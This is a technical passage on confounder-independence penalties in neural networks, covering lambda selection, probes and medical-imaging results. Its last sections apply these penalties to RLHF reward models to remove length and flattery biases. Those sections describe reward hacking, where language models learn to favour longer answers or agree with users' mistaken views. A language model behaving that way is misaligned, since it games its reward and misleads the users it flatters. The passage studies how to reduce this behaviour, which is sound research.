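In a small batch, chance correlation alone can keep R² above a low limit, which would make lambda increase without end. Dependence should therefore be measured over many batches or on a large held-out set. A limit on the wrong kind of dependence can also rule out good models. In the linear example, the best model that does not use C still has a covariance of 0.3 with C, so a limit of 0.1 would exclude that model.

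### Two-stage selection

Makar and colleagues choose lambda in two stages, which first remove the models that still depend on the confounder and then compare the rest on accuracy. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, describe the procedure in more detail:

1. Hold back a quarter of the training data for validation and divide it into five parts.
2. For each trained model, compute the MMD between confounder groups on each part, in the same way as in the training penalty.
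3. Use a t-test to check whether the mean of the five values differs from zero, and discard the model if the p-value is below 0.05.
4. Among the remaining models, take the one with the lowest prediction loss.

The first stage uses held-back data because a network can overfit the penalty, making the groups look alike in the training images while they still differ in new ones. The procedure needs confounder labels for the validation data but no data from the target population.

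With five parts, a model passes the test in step 3 whenever the mean is less than about 1.24 times the standard deviation between parts, so small, noisy validation sets let dependent models through. The test can also reject models with independent representations, because the estimate of the squared MMD is above zero on average even for them. A safer test shuffles the confounder values many times among cases with the same label and checks whether the actual MMD is larger than nearly all the MMDs from the shuffled data.

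A model that gives everyone the same prediction passes any independence test. The second stage normally eliminates such a model, unless no useful model has passed. The loss in the second stage should also be reweighted, because a model that passes the test may still use the confounder a little, which would lower its unweighted loss on data resembling the training data.

In experiments with birds on land and water backgrounds, Makar and colleagues varied the training penalty and the selection procedure separately. Most of the improvement came from weighting the data and the penalty during training. Two-stage selection with weighted measures added a smaller gain, mainly under large shifts.

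They also trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays in which most women had pneumonia and most men did not. On test data without this association, the AUROC was 0.75 with weighting, the penalty and two-stage selection together, 0.69 with weighting alone and 0.62 with ordinary training. On test data resembling the training data, it was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.71 respectively. The 0.71 is suspiciously low, because ordinary training should do well on such data and did best on it in Makar and D'Amour's similar experiment, so the comparison with weighting alone is more informative.

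### Batch size, schedules and placement

A conditional penalty needs larger batches than a marginal one because it splits each batch by label. With 16 cases per batch and a label that is positive in 10% of them, it compares the confounder groups on only one or two positive cases. Makar and colleagues avoid this split by weighting the cases so that label and confounder are unrelated, then applying a marginal penalty to the whole batch. In the bird experiment, models trained this way with a batch size of 16 were far more accurate than models trained with the conditional penalty. But the weights become unstable if some combinations of label and confounder are very rare.

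To choose between the conditional and weighted penalties, Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional penalty's value on the training and validation data. If it is much smaller on the training data, the network has overfitted it, and the weighted penalty may be better. In their pneumonia experiment, the conditional penalty was overfitted at a batch size of 64 and left the model somewhat dependent on sex. An unweighted marginal penalty made the model depend on sex in the opposite direction, like the negative weights in the table above.

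Balancing batches by label and confounder separately is not enough, because the two can still be correlated within a batch. A batch can have equal numbers of patients and controls, and of men and women, while most of the patients are women. Leming, Das and Im (2023), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, used separate balancing, with half of each batch balanced by diagnosis and the other half by one confounder at a time.

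Many training schedules start with a small lambda and raise it gradually. Early in training, H contains little information about the label, so a strong penalty can push the network towards a constant before it has learned anything useful. A common schedule multiplies the final lambda by

2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the share of training completed. The factor is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Rules that stop training or save the best model so far should ignore the period before lambda reaches its final value, or they may select a model that the penalty has hardly affected.

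Penalised networks also take longer to train. On the digit data in Müller and Berens's benchmark, ordinary training converged after 97 passes through the data, training with distance correlation after 536, and training with MINE after 4,451. If networks train for the same short time at every lambda, large values can look worse than they are.

Results also vary between runs. Shah and colleagues found the penalty version of metadata normalisation very difficult to tune. In their blob experiment with a batch size of 1,024, its average accuracy over 100 runs had a 95% interval of about ±2 percentage points. This implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between single runs, so comparing settings with one run each would be unreliable.

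A penalty can act on the final prediction, the last representation or earlier layers. The prediction is often a single number, so its dependence on the confounder is easy to estimate, but penalising only the prediction can leave information about the confounder in H. Linear removal works best when applied directly before a linear output.

In small convolutional networks, Shah and colleagues found that their regression layer removed the confounder about equally well wherever they put it, but accuracy depended on its position. The best compromise was a layer after every convolution and another before the output. In their transformer for skin lesions, a single layer before the output worked best, so the layer's position needs to be tuned for each architecture.

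Adversarial training may require a different architecture. Leming and colleagues report that larger standard networks such as ResNet and DenseNet either failed to converge with their adversary or did worse than a simple network with four convolutional layers.

### Checking with a new probe

A small penalty value can also result from a weak adversary, a linear measure or a noisy estimate, so the best check is to freeze the network and train new probes to predict the confounder from H. At least one probe should be nonlinear, such as a small neural network, boosted trees or a nearest-neighbour classifier.

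The probe should be trained and tested on data in which the label and confounder are not associated. In the confounded X-rays, a perfect effusion detector that ignored sex would still allow a probe to guess sex correctly 95% of the time. Balancing only the test data is not enough, because a probe trained on the confounded images may learn to guess sex from the effusion and then fail on balanced images, even if H also contains direct information about sex. Giving the probe the label as an extra input helps it detect differences that have opposite directions in the two label groups and cancel overall.

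Leming and colleagues used a weaker check. They trained a network on 17,076 brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease while removing 11 confounders, including age and sex. The adversary's AUROC for each confounder was within 0.1 of chance, but the encoder had been trained against that same adversary, so a new probe might have recovered more information about the confounders.

Their accuracy figures are inconclusive. On all age-matched test scans, accuracy was 57.9% with both the adversary and ordinary training. After they dropped scans on which ten copies of each model disagreed, accuracy was 79.2% against 68.4%, but this left 706 scans for one method and 1,238 for the other, so the two figures come from different sets of patients.

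Müller and Berens used a new probe for every method in their benchmark. It predicts the confounder by a vote among the 30 cases with the most similar representations. They applied it to the whole representation for the adversary and to only the two numbers meant for the label for the other methods. They evaluated it on balanced test data, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Method | Digits: stroke thickness | Chest X-rays: sex | Retinal scans: image filter |
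|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversary | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversary with rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MINE with rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| MMD between halves | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD between halves, with rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

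Only MINE, with or without rebalancing, and distance correlation with rebalancing brought leakage close to chance on all three datasets. With the adversary, leakage was still 69% on the X-rays and 76% on the retinal scans, even though training had pushed the adversary to fail.

With 200 test images, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a probe accuracy of 53% does not differ clearly from chance. Nearest-neighbour probes work well on the two- or four-number representations used here but can miss information in representations with thousands of dimensions. It is safer to try several kinds of probe and report the one that recovers the most information.

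### Leakage and robustness can come apart

A model may store the confounder without using it. On the digits, rebalancing left 84% leakage, slightly more than ordinary training, but the AUROC on the inverted test set rose from 88 to 97. Combining rebalancing with MMD between halves left 98% leakage and also reached an AUROC of 97. The final classifier was linear, so it could ignore a direction of H that encoded stroke thickness and use another that encoded the digit.

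On the X-rays, rebalancing and the adversary left almost the same leakage, 67% and 69%, but their AUROCs on the inverted set were 84 and 64. Low leakage does not guarantee accuracy, since a constant representation leaks nothing about the confounder but also contains no information about the label. A second probe that predicts the label helps detect this loss of information. For effusion, it was correct in 80% of cases with MINE, 76% with rebalancing and 71% with distance correlation alone.

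Leakage matters mainly when another model will reuse the representation. For a fixed classifier, robustness is the more direct measure. Makar and D'Amour test robustness by resampling held-out X-rays into six sets, each with a different association between sex and pneumonia, and comparing the loss across the sets.

The direction of the change also indicates how the model uses the confounder. In the linear example, the error is 0.524 + b² − 1.22br, where b is the weight on the confounder. If the error rises as the association r weakens and reverses, b is positive and the model still uses the confounder. If the error falls, b is negative and the penalty has overcorrected. If the error stays constant, the model ignores C, even if a probe can still detect C in H.

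### A procedure for choosing and checking lambda

1. Decide from knowledge of how the data arose whether the penalty should be marginal or conditional, and which shifts are likely.
2. Record the confounder for some held-out cases and divide them into separate sets for selection, probes and the final test. Count the cases in the rarest combination of label and confounder. If there are only a few dozen, select on a reweighted average instead of the worst group.
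3. Train an ordinary model and a rebalanced one for comparison.
4. Increase lambda from a value with no visible effect until the predictions become constant. Train each setting to convergence, at least three times.
5. Discard settings that give nearly constant predictions or fail a shuffling test for independence. Of the rest, take the one with the lowest reweighted loss, or the smallest lambda if several are equally good.
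6. Freeze the chosen model and train several new probes on balanced data, for the label as well as the confounder.
7. Measure the loss on test sets with a weaker, absent and reversed association. If it changes steadily in one direction, adjust lambda and repeat from step 5, with new test cases for the final figures.
8. Compare the result with both models from step 3, on familiar and on shifted data. If the gain over rebalancing is smaller than the variation between runs and nobody will reuse the representation, use the rebalanced model without a penalty.

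## What happens when reward models are made independent of length or flattery?

A reward model scores answers according to how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train a language model. The input X is a prompt with an answer, and the label Y records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator chose. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, the usual model gives the probability that the annotator chooses the first answer as

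1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Length is a confounder because annotators tend to choose longer answers, even if the extra text adds nothing. Agreement is another, because people like to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found prompts where public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agree with a user's bias than to answers that correct it. Training itself shifts the data, through what researchers call reward hacking. If longer answers score higher, the language model learns to write longer answers, and length stops being a sign of quality.

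### An MMD penalty between length bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into 10, 20 or 30 bins by length and penalise the MMD between every two bins:

preference loss + lambda × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other)

This is the marginal version. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. The paper's text describes a penalty on the latent representation H, but the stated loss compares the rewards themselves, so H can still contain information about length. This matters little if the language model learns only from the reward.

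A batch of 128 pairs has 256 answers, so with 30 bins, each bin holds eight or nine answers on average, or about four in the conditional version. With so few answers per bin, the MMD estimates are noisy.

To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter language model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. This share fell to 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

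This ranking fits the causal rule from Veitch and colleagues and its extensions. The researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the label caused the confounder, and in that case the rule calls for the conditional penalty. But the measure is a poor guide to how often the phrase appeared. If every answer had the same chance of containing it, 19.8% would mean that 96.8% of answers still contained it. That chance surely varies between prompts, so the true drop may be much larger. The user's suggestion was correct, so the experiment tests whether a stock phrase can be removed, not whether the model will contradict a mistaken user.

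A second experiment used reviews, and the chosen answer was the correct sentiment, "positive" or "negative". Wang and colleagues selected the training data so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as music in film reviews. The table shows accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, followed by a bias score, where 0 means no bias.

| Reviews and concept | Ordinary | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
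|---|---|---|---|
| Films, music | 74.0% / 13.5 | 88.4% / 9.5 | 55.7% / 2.9 |
| Yelp, price | 71.5% / 18.9 | 98.4% / 6.9 | 99.0% / 0.5 |
| Shoes, size | 54.1% / −4.1 | 53.3% / −1.6 | 85.9% / −2.4 |

On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most but lowered accuracy to nearly chance, and a model that guesses at random would also show no bias. On the shoe and Yelp datasets, it had the highest accuracy. The causal rule does not explain this difference, because every review comes with both a chosen and a rejected answer, so the concept is unrelated to which answer is chosen. The penalty weight may matter more, because for both versions of the penalty it was at least three times as large on film reviews as on either of the other datasets.

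Wang and colleagues trained 60 language models using reward models penalised for depending on length, and 56 using an ordinary reward model, most of these with a direct penalty on answer length. At similar lengths, the first group generally won more comparisons against the starting model. Reward models with a larger penalty weight (lambda) also ranked shorter answers higher. In a separate test on decisions about people, the average effect of age, race and gender fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one.

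### Giving length its own output

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, compute two scores from the same representation, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices. Three further terms in the loss keep the scores apart:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length) + |product of the two weight vectors|

The first removes the linear relation between the quality score and length, and the second makes the length score track length. The third pushes the two scores to use orthogonal directions of H. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. H can still encode length, and the length score can account for the annotators' preference for long answers, much as the gender term did in Landeiro and Culotta's location classifier.

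With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. People chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on these pairs and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on the others.

These figures imply that the ordinary reward model gave the longer answer the higher score in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. Both rates are above the annotators' 66%, even though ODIN's scores have almost no correlation with length. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, so it can be zero while longer answers to the same prompt still tend to score higher.

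Language models trained with ODIN nevertheless did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 rated their answers higher at equal average lengths of about 210 tokens (word pieces) or more, even when training with the ordinary reward model also included a length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight student raters also favored the ODIN-trained models.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) similarly separates flattery by building the reward from scores on named criteria. The fitted weight on flattery was positive, although the written principles behind the preferences discourage flattery. Replacing this weight with a penalty made the language model's ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text left out of training.

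### When length or agreement is a good reason

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a step the shorter one leaves out. Length then results from quality, so a marginal penalty removes part of what the reward model should measure. In ODIN's test data, a model that picks the longer answer only half the time can agree with the annotators on at most 84% of pairs. Accuracy is well below that limit, but it is unclear from the data how much of the annotators' preference for length was justified.

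The conditional penalty allows longer answers to score higher on average if annotators choose them more often. But a chosen answer was only preferred to one other answer, which may have been terrible. Longer chosen answers may still be better than shorter chosen ones, and the penalty discourages the reward model from scoring them higher.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a more precise standard, which is that extra words should not change which answer scores higher when correctness stays the same. For school maths problems, they compared incorrect answers with two sets of correct ones, a short set averaging 171 words and a wordy set averaging 477. An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove this preference, scored an incorrect answer above a wordy correct one more often than above a short correct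 one. Deleting a single direction from the representation narrowed the gap between short and wordy answers in both cases, without lowering accuracy on the short answers.

The same approach failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting the direction for agreement could not lower this rate without also lowering agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

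*BiasReducer* (2026) selects which dependence to reduce for each new dataset, prioritizing the attribute that the rewards depend on most. This could avoid correcting for length where it has little influence, but a strong dependence on length is not necessarily spurious.

### Comparisons on newer models

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ODIN and the MMD penalty on 7-billion-parameter models. It also proposes CausalRM, which splits H into two parts and computes the reward from one. Adversarial training removes information about the preference from the other part, and a separate penalty limits how much information each part can hold. CausalRM does not require measuring length or flattery.

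The first two results columns show accuracy on pairs of maths answers, with length as the confounder. The last two are for dialogue, where a stock opening phrase appeared in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers in the training data, and in 30% of both in the test data.

| Reward model | Maths, familiar data | Maths, new data | Phrase, familiar data | Phrase, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
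| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

These results support Wang and colleagues on stock phrases. For length, the gains from ODIN and MMD on new data are only about as large as the variation between runs. The average reward still differed between length bins, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for MMD and 0.03 for CausalRM. The unpenalised reward models tended to give longer maths answers lower scores, so the direction of the length bias depends on the data.

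Yang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter CausalRM, which was more accurate than the 7-billion version on five of seven benchmarks. But they trained no ordinary, ODIN or MMD model at that size, so the experiment does not show whether such penalties still help in larger models.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that an MMD penalty can force the reward model to give equal scores to groups of answers that differ in quality. They instead subtract the rejected answer's representation from the chosen answer's and train a classifier to predict from the difference which answer is longer. They train the reward model to make this prediction fail. Because the difference is always chosen minus rejected, the penalty is in effect conditional on which answer was chosen.

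The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47 on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the language model trained with this reward wrote shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 61.4% with a direct length penalty. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one benchmark, TriviaQA. Li and colleagues did not test the MMD penalty, whose code was not public. Yang and colleagues found that the MMD penalty raised accuracy slightly, so the objection remains mostly theoretical.

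Li and colleagues also penalised length and flattery together. In one setting, they added a flattering phrase to rejected answers in the test data. Accuracy was 82.6% with the ordinary reward model, 88.6% with the flattery penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties. The correlation with length also fell less with both penalties than with the length penalty alone.

### What reinforcement learning does with the corrected reward

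Accuracy on fixed pairs of answers can be a poor guide to how a reward model performs in training. Yang and colleagues tested InfoRM, a method that compresses H without naming any confounder. On familiar maths data, its accuracy was 66.1%, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the language model trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning. Training with the ordinary reward model gave 67.8%, and training with CausalRM gave 74.0%. Yang and colleagues did not run this test with ODIN or the MMD penalty.

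Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model while subtracting a length penalty from the reward. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy and flattery did not change significantly. A length penalty is a cruder correction than an MMD penalty, so these results are only indirect evidence about MMD penalties.

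A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are jointly Gaussian among the starting model's answers, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes words. The reward is length plus confidence, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1. The best trained model then shifts each average by the covariance matrix times the reward's weights:

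- With both terms in the reward, length and confidence each rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- With only confidence in the reward, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1.

Removing length from the reward thus doubles the rise in confidence. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting model, confidence would rise by 1 with or without length in the reward, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as on the reward.

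Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that the same corrected reward model, with identical results on a fixed test set, can remove a bias, replace it with another or overcorrect for it, depending on the starting language model. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend using each corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among those models' answers, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.
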